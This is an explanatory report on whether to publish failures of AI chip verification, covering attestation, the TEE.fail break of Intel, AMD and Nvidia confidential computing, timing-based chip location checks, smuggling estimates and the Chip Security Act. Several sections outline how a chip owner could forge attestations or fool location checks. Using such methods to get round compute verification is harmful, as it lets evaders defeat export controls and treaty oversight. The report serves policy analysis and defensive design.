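# Disclosing failures of AI compute verification

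## What AI compute verification checks, and what disclosing a failure means

AI compute verification means checking where AI chips are and what their owners do with them. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialised chips housed by the thousand in data centres. A government may want such checks to enforce its export controls, and states that agree to limit AI development may want them to confirm that the others are complying. Such agreements are still proposals, but export controls are in force and growing. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts AI chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Such a rule is hard to enforce without knowing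 where chips go after they are sold.

A verification regime is the set of rules, devices, inspections and institutions that does this checking. The verifier is the party that checks, and an evader is a party that wants to break the rule undetected. Regimes can fail, and in 2025 researchers publicly broke the secure-hardware features on which many verification proposals rely. Publishing such a failure could strengthen the checks by prompting repairs, or weaken them by informing evaders. This debate predates AI. In counterterrorism, according to *Protecting Sensitive Information*, people who publicise weaknesses commonly argue that exposure forces repairs nobody would otherwise make, while critics say it recklessly endangers the public.

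### Why chips, and what a verifier needs to know

AI development needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that have to be made, shipped, housed and powered. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, bases its case for verifying compute on this difference. Developers cannot do without compute, and the amount used to train the most advanced models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large installations are easier to monitor than data or code, and a verifier can count chips and measure their capacity. There are also few suppliers, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need and only one, ASML,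 makes the lithography machines. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) notes that the best consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so any agreement has to decide which chips it covers.

A verifier wants to know where an owner's chips are, what they ran, and whether the owner has declared all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turns these questions into four claims to test: that the owner's account of each declared use is accurate, that the use it describes is permitted, that the declared data centres have done no undeclared large-scale work, and that there are no large undeclared data centres. The verifier has to test all four well, because an evader will exploit whichever one is tested least well.

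Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem into three cases: chips already under monitoring, new chips leaving the factory, and existing chips that nobody has declared. Most proposals concentrate on the monitored chips. Public information helps somewhat with the rest. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but knowing who owns a chip does not reveal which building it is in or what it is used for. To learn that, the verifier usually needs the owner's help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) states that checks on chip use assume a known owner who cooperates, and that their value depends on how much of the total stock they cover.

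### The tools

The oldest tool is human inspection. Inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024) observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this could begin at once if the host lets inspectors in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive. It rates video walkthroughs, in which a remote auditor directs the camera, as slightly less established and slightly less invasive.

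Location verification requires less of the host. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classifies the method as novel and non-invasive, and lawmakers and chip companies are already pursuing it. The distance limit holds only if the reply came from the right chip, which attestation is meant to confirm. An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its own identity and the software it is running. The chip signs with a private key, a secret number stored inside it, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. Attestation is reliable only if the chip's owner cannot extract the key.

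A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep data and code safe even from the machine's operator. Chip companies sell versions of it as "confidential computing", mainly so that cloud customers don't have to trust the cloud provider. It is also useful for verification, because two parties can run a program they have both inspected on data they keep secret from each other. The UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated this. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but notes that its makers did not design it to withstand attack by a great power, and that betting against the United States or China "might be foolhardy".

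Other devices sit outside the chip. Some record the traffic between chips and others measure power use, and a verifier can compare the readings with what the owner declared. Researchers are still working on these methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, proposes a way to gather raw evidence of a cluster's computing from its network traffic, but leaves the search for undeclared chips to other work. Harack and colleagues estimate that outside devices might take as little as several months of focused work, while chips with new built-in features would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's compute. Outside devices can also use older and simpler components that both sides can examine, whereas an advanced AI chip is too complex for anyone to check its whole structure without destroying it.

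Experts disagree about how far to trust any of this. The UN board found that experts' estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues are hopeful about the long run, but expect that evaders could get around both the on-chip and the outside devices until much more research is done.

### Three kinds of failure

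The word "broken" covers failures with very different consequences. The mildest is a flaw in a proposed design, which the designer revises or abandons after someone shows how it would fail. No regime was relying on the design, so an evader gains nothing today. Harack and colleagues want more of this criticism and suggest paying for it through bug bounties, which are rewards for finding faults.

Software security routinely deals with flaws in deployed systems that the maker can patch, and the main concern is the time between discovery and repair. In compute verification, the chip's owner has to install the patch and may not want to. Attestation can help unless the flaw is in the attestation itself. The signed statement identifies the software on the chip, so the verifier can reject statements from chips that lack the fix.

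The most serious case is a flaw in deployed hardware that can't be patched. Baker and colleagues list the possible need to replace insecure chips among the main drawbacks of on-chip verification. Replacement on that scale takes years, during which anyone who knows of the flaw can exploit it. Scher and Thiergart stress that greater access, such as physical inspection, can often substitute for technology that does not work. A verifier can send inspectors, attach external devices, or give less weight to what the chips report, but it will do so only once it learns of the flaw.

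### What a finder can do

Someone who discovers a flaw can keep quiet, tell the vendor or the verifier, publish that a break exists but withhold the details a reader would need to repeat it, or publish everything.

| Choice | Evader | Vendor | Verifier | Other parties to an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Learns nothing, unless it finds the flaw itself | Learns nothing | Learns nothing | Learn nothing |
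| Telling the vendor or verifier | Learns nothing, unless word leaks | Can start on a fix, if the finder tells it | Can discount the evidence, if the finder tells it | Learn nothing |
| Publishing the fact only | Learns that a search would succeed, and roughly where | Comes under pressure, but needs the details privately | Knows which evidence to doubt | Know the same, but must take the finder's word |
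| Publishing everything | Learns the method | Can start on a fix | Can test its own equipment | Can check the claim for themselves |

A finder can also combine the choices, as software researchers normally do when they tell the vendor first and the public after a fix or a deadline. But in verification, the vendor and the verifier are different bodies. If a finder tells only the vendor, the vendor may write a patch while the verifier keeps accepting evidence it should doubt.

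Even a confidential warning to a verifier may alert a state that is evading the agreement. Harack and colleagues describe some agreements under which each state proves its own compliance and checks everyone else's, so a state that verifies another country's chips also owns chips that other states verify.

How much detail defenders need also depends on the kind of failure. If a flaw can be patched, at least the vendor needs to know how it is exploited. If the flaw is in the hardware and cannot be repaired, the verifier has to respond with inspectors and outside devices, and to send those it mostly needs to know that the flaw is real. Publishing the full method then helps defenders less, although it does settle arguments with a vendor that denies the problem.

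### Kerckhoffs and Swire

Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military cryptography, a standard text on secrecy among security specialists, sets out six principles for a cipher system. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. It should stay secure even when everything about its design is known, as long as the key is hidden. The principle requires designers to assume that the enemy has the plans, but not to publish them. It also gives no direct guidance on what to do after finding a hole in a system already in use. For AI chips, it means that the design of an attestation scheme may be public but the private key must stay secret.

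Peter Swire, an American law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, took up the question that Kerckhoffs left. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, posted to a mailing list of security researchers, Swire (2004) contrasted two slogans: "there is no security through obscurity" and "loose lips sink ships". His model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. When disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, openness is better, and Swire names this case after open-source software. In the military case, the reverse holds and secrecy is better. If both sides gain a lot, the information should be shared selectively, and if neither gains much, it belongs in the public domain.

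Whether secrecy helps security depends largely on whether attackers can try again. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an early draft of the theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first trespasser, but the next one walks round it. Attackers can try endlessly and with little effort to break software, firewalls and encryption, so hidden traps in them do not stay hidden. A concealed camera is different, since an intruder can come and go many times and never learn that it is there. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a security blog's comment on the model, identifies the variable behind this contrast, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack.

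Secrecy protects some parts of compute verification better than others. An evader who owns a chip can probe its protections in private for as long as it likes, so keeping their workings secret will delay it only a little. Secrecy is more useful for the choice of which records to audit and the exact content of a test. According to Harack, an owner who knows a test's content in advance can "teach to the test", passing while defying its purpose. Publishing a weakness in a chip is therefore quite different from publishing next month's test questions, even if both are called transparency.

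Swire's model also depends on somebody weighing the two effects honestly, but the parties best placed to do so have other interests. He argued in the 2001 draft that government agencies and companies with monopoly power tend to keep more secret than is good for society. A later article by Swire, outlined in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats competitive advantage as a second motive, largely independent of security. A chip vendor that asks a finder to stay silent may have either motive or both.

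### Why verification is different from ordinary security

In ordinary computer security, a machine's owner wants flaws fixed and the attacker is somebody else. In verification, the owner is the party under inspection, and in Baker and colleagues' on-chip approach, the owner's own chips help to verify its compliance. A weakness that requires physical access would matter little to a bank, because a thief would first have to get into the server room, but it may matter a great deal here because the owner keeps the hardware in its own building. The usual remedies, such as advising owners to update their systems, are also weaker because the owner may have reasons to ignore them.

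A verification regime also works partly because others believe in it. The UN board lists three uses of verification: detecting violations, deterring them, and building confidence by letting parties demonstrate that they comply. Only detection depends purely on whether the equipment works. Deterrence depends on what a possible evader thinks the equipment can do, and confidence depends on what everyone else thinks it can do. Harack and colleagues write that if states cannot detect defection, an agreement is unlikely to change much of what they do.

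The case for keeping a flaw secret is therefore stronger than in ordinary security. A flawed check still deters evaders who don't know about the flaw, and publishing it ends that deterrence. But the finder can seldom know who else has found it. If an evader has, the other parties keep restraining themselves in return for worthless assurances, which leaves them worse off than if they knew they had no check. Honest owners can lose too, because once attestations can be forged, a true one no longer proves anything, and a compliant company or state needs another way to show that it has kept the rules.

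The effect of a published break on confidence in verification will depend on what other evidence the verifier has. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, including chip features, network taps, power sensors and whistleblower programmes, so that one can fail without disabling the others. Many of these technologies do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. Until they have been built and tested, a break in the chip features would leave the verifier relying on inspectors, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

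## Secure-hardware attestation broken in public, 2025

TEE.fail, published by academic researchers in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server could undermine attestation on current Intel and AMD processors, and neither company offered a fix. Confidential computing on chips from Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, relies on those processors, so the break affected it too. Many proposals for verifying AI compute depend on the same technology.

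### What an attestation is meant to prove

Attestation lets a company that rents a cloud server check remotely what software the server is running. Gloria Z (2026) explains the procedure in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. The chip's manufacturer issues certificates that show which signing keys belong to genuine chips. When the server starts, the chip records a hash of the software being loaded. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if the software changes. The chip then signs a report containing the hash. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the hash with that of the program it expected. If both checks pass, the customer concludes that the program started unaltered on a genuine chip.

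An AI server contains general-purpose processors (CPUs), often from Intel or AMD, and graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the AI work. The GPU has its own attestation, which, according to Nvidia's documentation, proves that the GPU is genuine and is running authentic Nvidia firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. But the customer's program starts in a protected area on the CPU and collects and passes on the GPU's attestation, so that attestation loses much of its value if the CPU's is worthless.

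In an AI agreement, a verifier would take the customer's place. A company might declare that a data centre serves only approved models and that every request passes through safety filters. With attestation, the verifier could confirm that the data centre was running the declared software, without reading users' conversations or seeing the model.

Gloria Z also gives practical reasons for preferring this approach. One alternative, a zero-knowledge proof, could show cryptographically that an answer came from a particular model without revealing anything else, but producing the proof slows the model down by several orders of magnitude. Google, Microsoft and Tencent already offer trusted execution environments in their clouds, and Apple and WhatsApp have designed private AI services around them. These companies want to convince customers that the provider cannot read their data, so they are already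 paying for some of the engineering that a verifier would need.

### The break and its disclosure

The TEE.fail team came from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in a later poster, *TEE.fail*. On Intel's processors, the team obtained a key that let them sign false attestations, taking it from a machine with the status Intel gives to fully trusted, up-to-date systems. On AMD's newest server processors, they recovered secrets from inside a protected area. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI workloads without any protection. Weeks earlier, two related attacks, WireTap from the same universities and Battering RAM from another group, had defeated protections on older server hardware.

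Chuang and colleagues also showed that a hobbyist could afford to mount a physical attack on a trusted execution environment. Services that relied on these environments had often argued that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory and expensive instruments.

The TEE.Fail researchers notified Intel in April 2025, Nvidia in June and AMD in August, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*. Intel and AMD published their notices on 28 October, so the embargo, the agreed period during which a reported flaw is kept from the public, lasted about six months for Intel, four for Nvidia and two for AMD. CyberInsider reports that the researchers also notified the operators of affected services. AMD thanked the team in its notice for taking part in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the practice of telling vendors about a flaw before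 the public. When the embargo ended, the team released a full paper and, as SecurityWeek reported, schematics of the equipment it had built.

None of these accounts mentions a verification body among those told in advance. No AI agreement was in force for such a body to monitor, and there is no established practice of notifying one.

### Whether the vendors planned a fix

Press reports described the vendors' responses differently. According to CyberInsider, all the vendors were "reportedly evaluating mitigations" and changes to their threat models, which list the attackers and attacks that a vendor undertakes to defend its product against. SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD considered attacks requiring physical access to be outside their threat models.

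AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel confirmed in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the attack works on several recent generations of its server processors, including Xeon 6, and said the research does not change its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. There is less evidence of Nvidia's response, but Cybersecurity Help reported that the company had acknowledged the finding and was preparing a public statement.

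Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them it could not fix the weakness in current CPUs by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions that a manufacturer can change after sale. When vendors moved the underlying technology from personal computers to servers, they gave up some protections so that it could cover far more data. The researchers think that restoring those protections at server scale needs further research, and they expect physical attacks of this kind to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

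Vendors sometimes fix flaws that they consider out of scope. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a flaw other than TEE.fail that also required physical access. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes that flaw as outside the threat model too, but the company provided mitigations as an extra layer of defence. It also released mitigations for a flaw that a malicious host could exploit through software, which its threat model does cover. Vendors therefore feel obliged to fix only the flaws their threat models cover, and any fix also depends on what the hardware allows. Intel and AMD felt no obligation to fix TEE.fail, and Intel also had no way to fix it.

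The exclusion also affects how visible a flaw is. The Hacker News (2025) quoted Intel as saying that it did not plan to issue a CVE for WireTap. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue that security teams use to track known flaws, so a team that relies only on the catalogue could miss a flaw without one. Attestation gives no warning either. A verifier can normally reject a chip that lacks the latest update, but the Intel machine in TEE.fail already had a fully up-to-date status. Even where vendors can act, the status they report may be slow to change. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk records that vulnerable platforms still counted as trusted months after two disclosures in 2022.

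In *Breaking the Root of Trust*, Bryant (2026), a senior director at Intel, reviews five serious hardware vulnerabilities, all in AMD products. Bryant writes that outside researchers have broken confidential computing and other basic guarantees on other companies' platforms, but have found no such issues on Intel's latest ones. That claim holds only if physical attacks are defined as out of scope. The article does not mention the physical attack TEE.fail, although Intel had acknowledged seven months earlier that it worked on Xeon 6. Verifiers who relied on the article would be badly misled about the attack that matters most to them.

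### A trusted operator and a suspect operator

The Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry's association, defines its goal as reducing the ability of a platform's owner or operator to access the data inside, to the point where an attack is not worth attempting. *Confidential Computing*, a survey of the field by Bertani et al., starts from this definition. Nvidia's documentation likewise describes deployments in which the infrastructure's owner is outside the trust boundary. A customer could easily read such statements as a promise of protection against whoever runs the machine.

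Vendors promise less than that. They assume that an operator may run malicious software, or employ an administrator who does, but will use measures such as locked cages and security cameras to keep intruders and disloyal staff away from the hardware. This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, because a large provider that tampered with a client's server would put its contracts and reputation at risk.

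The computer security writer Bruce Schneier rejected the vendors' defence in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). He accepted that the attacks required physical access, but called this "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". AMD could answer that its technical paper had already listed physical attacks as out of scope. Schneier's complaint is more persuasive as a criticism of how the industry presents the technology. For example, an Nvidia blog post on its H100 chip lists physical attacks among the threats to cloud data, then offers confidential computing as a solution.

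Whichever side is right about cloud computing, the vendors' assumption fails in an arms-control agreement, where the operator is the party under inspection and can work on its chips unobserved for months. Gloria Z writes that all these weaknesses are in scope under a treaty, and calls extracting keys through physical access "relatively low-hanging fruit". Unlike a dishonest cloud provider cutting corners for money, a state that wanted to train a forbidden model could use its intelligence services and might have influence over the chip's manufacturer. Gloria Z therefore thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from a single country.

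Enforcing export controls raises a similar problem. A company that has obtained chips illegally will keep them in its own building, and it has no reason to stop its staff from extracting the keys stored in the chips.

In April 2026 Tom's Hardware reported another attack, in which a malicious cloud host could forge AMD attestations without physical access to the machine. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against this kind of threat. Even if an agreement secured every server room, its parties would still need to keep up with software flaws.

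### How far outsiders can examine the chips

TEE.fail reached Nvidia's system through the CPU. Other researchers have tried to examine Nvidia's part directly and found it hard to learn how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University had to assemble their account in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) from incomplete public information. They reported their security findings to Nvidia.

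*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026), a later paper by the same team, explains the obstacles. Nvidia's patents contain more technical detail than its white papers, but their language is legalistic and covers many possible designs. The company has published the source code of some components, but most of the others are built into the chips or available only in compiled form. Nvidia also added the new protections on top of older components, which makes the system harder to understand.

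In a less confrontational kind of review, the security company CENSUS studied how the attestations of different components fit together on Google's cloud. It shared the first version of its report with Google and Intel for comment, and nine days later published a lightly corrected version, *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025). Reviews like this can help users understand what an attestation covers without giving anyone a new way to forge one.

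The secrecy of Nvidia's design would only slightly delay a state that owns the chips. It mostly hinders academics and smaller governments, who would otherwise help find the flaws.

Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using trusted execution environments in governance. An inspector might gain access to a manufacturer's design and production records, but everyone else would have to trust the inspector. Several projects, including OpenTitan and Caliptra, publish open designs for security components, some of which are already in commercial products. Open designs would let rival states examine the same plans before agreeing to rely on them, but would not reveal whether a factory had followed those plans when building a particular chip.

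### What changed after publication

Intel now describes the limits of its protection more plainly. In November 2025, the month after TEE.fail, it published a technical paper on how its processors protect data in memory, which it revised in April 2026. Intel (2026) rates these protections as complete against software attacks in every category, but as partial or absent against physical attacks. Intel does not present the paper as a reply to TEE.fail, so the timing only suggests a connection. The paper contains guidance but no fix, and the April revision shows that the limits remained six months after the disclosure.

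Customers changed their behaviour more than vendors did. Many of the services most exposed to the break were blockchain networks, which had adopted trusted execution environments to avoid trusting the people who ran their machines. Some let anyone with a valid attestation join from any location. Chuang and colleagues report that after their disclosure such services began checking that machines were in a trusted cloud. Several were also adopting lists of individual processors known to be in secure places, and refusing to send secrets to any others.

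These measures depend on trusting the operator again. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, had relied on the same trust days before TEE.fail became public, when it responded to a different attack on Intel's technology. It concluded in its *T-time attack analysis* (2025) that none of its products was directly affected, because it used cloud providers that it trusted not to interfere. A business can reasonably trust a large cloud company, but two rival states cannot solve their verification problem by trusting each other's data centres. A location check that relies on the chip's own key has the same weakness it is meant to fix, so a verifier would have to secure the room with its own guards, cameras or seals.

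Governance researchers have responded by claiming less for the technology. Gloria Z wrote the June 2026 analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence. The analysis takes physical attacks as a given but still recommends continued investment, arguing that years of testing can build confidence in complex systems and that commercial demand will pay for much of the work. The vendors' response to TEE.fail is evidence against the claim about commercial demand, since demand from cloud customers did not lead Intel or AMD to defend against physical attacks. Gloria Z also concedes that a company gains little from making its product withstand extreme adversaries.

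The analysis also identifies two problems that would remain even if every chip kept its key safe. An attestation describes one deployment of software, not everything else the machine might be doing. The manufacturer, or anyone who gained control of its certificates, could also in principle vouch for a chip that did not exist. Gloria Z finds no settled solution to either problem and suggests combining attestation with power and network measurements, random challenges and repeated computations. Researchers are also working on designs that avoid trusting any single chip.

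When TEE.fail became public, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside the laboratory. This is less reassuring than it would be for most software flaws, where victims may notice stolen data or a damaged system. A successfully forged attestation looks valid, and the forger may be the only party able to inspect the hardware.

### Whether the researchers were right to publish

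The best argument for publication is that users were relying on a guarantee that did not cover them. The vendors' technical documents already excluded physical attacks, but blockchain services kept accepting machines from unknown operators until an attack was demonstrated publicly. Publication also alerted the designers of AI agreements to the problem before any agreement depended on these chips.

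Even without publication, the weakness might not have stayed secret for long. Battering RAM and WireTap came from independent groups within weeks of each other, and both used physical access to attack the same kind of protection. If two university teams could do this, a government with a hardware laboratory probably could too. That government would then have known that attestations could be forged, while the other parties to an agreement still trusted them.

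Publication also carried a risk, because the affected processors will stay in data centres for years and their owners cannot patch them. It gave all those owners a reason to try the attack. It probably made little difference to the most capable states, but it would help a smaller evader more, such as a company hiding smuggled chips, which might not have found the weakness or known how little it would cost to exploit.

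This objection applies mainly to publishing the details someone would need to repeat the break. A verifier needed to know that a chip's owner could forge its attestations at low cost and that no update would prevent this. Intel and AMD accepted that the attack worked and had no patch to test, so publishing the method did little to help them. It did let other specialists check the researchers' claim about cost, which mattered because so many services had dismissed physical attacks as impractical, but an independent laboratory could have confirmed that claim privately. The case for publishing the result is therefore much stronger than the case for publishing the schematics.

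The embargo is harder to justify from a verifier's point of view. An embargo usually gives a vendor time to prepare a repair. This one gave the companies time to write their notices and the researchers time to warn some of the affected services, but it produced no fix for the chips. If an agreement had relied on Intel's attestations in 2025, its verifier could have accepted them as evidence for six months while Intel knew that a chip's owner could forge them.

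## Tracking where exported AI chips are

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have repeatedly evaded the restrictions. American officials want to check where a chip is after its sale. The most promising remote technique estimates a chip's location by timing its replies to messages. It relies on a secret key inside the chip, so it shares the weakness that the 2025 attacks exposed in attestation. Congress is close to requiring location checks, and Nvidia plans to require its own tracking software for some customers. These requirements will give smugglers a commercial reason to look for flaws.

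### How many chips smugglers divert

*Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is as much compute as one or two cutting-edge AI supercomputers had in early 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants chips tracked, cites an estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, worth $5 billion to $7 billion.

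These numbers are very uncertain. US prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, have built statistical models to estimate the rest. Feldgoise explains that the total depends on how much smuggling investigators have missed. If they have missed half of it, the total is twice what they have found, and if they have missed 90%, it is ten times as much.

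Other evidence confirms that the trade continues but doesn't establish its size. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that smugglers are taking computers with the company's chips into China.

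Chip supply chains make smuggling hard to catch. American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US agents have few chances to intervene. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, looks for diversion using trade data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own admissions and visits to overseas customers. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

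### Timing a chip's reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares ways of locating chips and concludes that measuring signal travel time is the most promising. Satellite positioning is much more precise but easier to falsify, and IAPS judged timing precise enough to be useful for export controls.

Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Singapore. A trusted server in the city sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the server sent the number. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip was at most 1,200 kilometres and the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from the server. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there.

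The real distance is usually much shorter than the limit because signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. The verifier still assumes the fastest possible journey, so that ordinary delays never make a distant chip look close.

A slow reply proves much less. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres away, a range that includes most of China, but it could also be in Singapore on a congested network. The verifier would repeat the test, try servers in other places or ask the owner for an explanation. Each server's reply time limits the chip's location to a circle on the map, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

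IAPS also recommended a central registry of chips. With a registry, the verifier would know which chips should be responding and could investigate any that stopped.

Supporters and opponents disagree about how mature the technique is. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls it a "proven technology". The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated the technique on Nvidia's H100 chips. That is good evidence that the timing check works when the chips' owner cooperates, but not that it would withstand a dishonest owner.

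### CSET's comparison of methods

In October 2026, Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published the most thorough public comparison so far of five families of methods: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, timing, and estimates based on which networks a chip connects to. Tavenner's interview sets out the comparison's main results.

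They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing met all four criteria. Every other method failed the security criterion, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies choose any method that passes.

The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. In every scenario, timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections did. The result therefore does not depend on a single guess about prices, though it does depend on the model being right about how smugglers respond to each check. CSET still regards inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results.

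Feldgoise describes the limitations of using signal timing to locate chips as serious. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), citing a Tech Times report, gives CSET's figure for the method's accuracy as about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart reliably. Light travels 20 miles and back in about a fifth of a millisecond, so even tiny delays make the location estimate less accurate.

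Timing also cannot show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. This is a good objection to treating location as proof of compliance, but a weaker one to using location to find chips that have left the country they are supposed to be in.

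Export enforcement can tolerate a location check that some people can beat, so CSET's rating of timing as secure may be compatible with the attacks of 2025. According to Feldgoise, the check is meant to generate leads for investigators and force smugglers to spend money on avoiding it, and nobody can know how much smuggling those costs would deter. Voltgrid News reports, again citing Tech Times, that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted. A treaty between rival states, which could afford to do this, would need a check that is much harder to beat.

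By publishing these limits, CSET tells smugglers very little that they could not work out from the speed of light or their own chips. The information is more useful to BIS and Congress, which might otherwise pay for timing alone and expect it to show who is training what.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced Senate and House versions of the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House version had seven original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment. Huizenga's office gave the vote as 42 to 0.

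The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill's extra work for BIS would take ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. That would pay for writing rules, processing licences and preparing reports, but not for a large team to test whether the tracking can be defeated.

The feasibility of tracking remained in dispute through the autumn. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the safeguards, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. If he is right, Nvidia kept quiet in public while its trade association told Congress that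 the requirements might be impossible. Sharing the company's assessment openly would have helped Congress without telling smugglers anything useful.

By then the Chip Security Act was one of three chip measures lawmakers were negotiating to add to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed all three. Politico called this a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill, and the Chip Security Act was not yet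 law.

### What the bill would reveal about failures

Huizenga offered a detailed version of the Act in an amendment to the House defence bill on 28 June 2026, though the negotiators may have changed it since. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits, attestations by a trusted company that controls the chips, location checks based on timing, or another method the Secretary considers reliable.

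The duty to report tampering has become weaker. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original Senate bill would have required exporters to report any credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use. Huizenga's June text lets the Secretary decide whether to impose a reporting duty at all. The final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a forbidden country. That duty could cover evidence of tampering or attempted tampering, but companies would first have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

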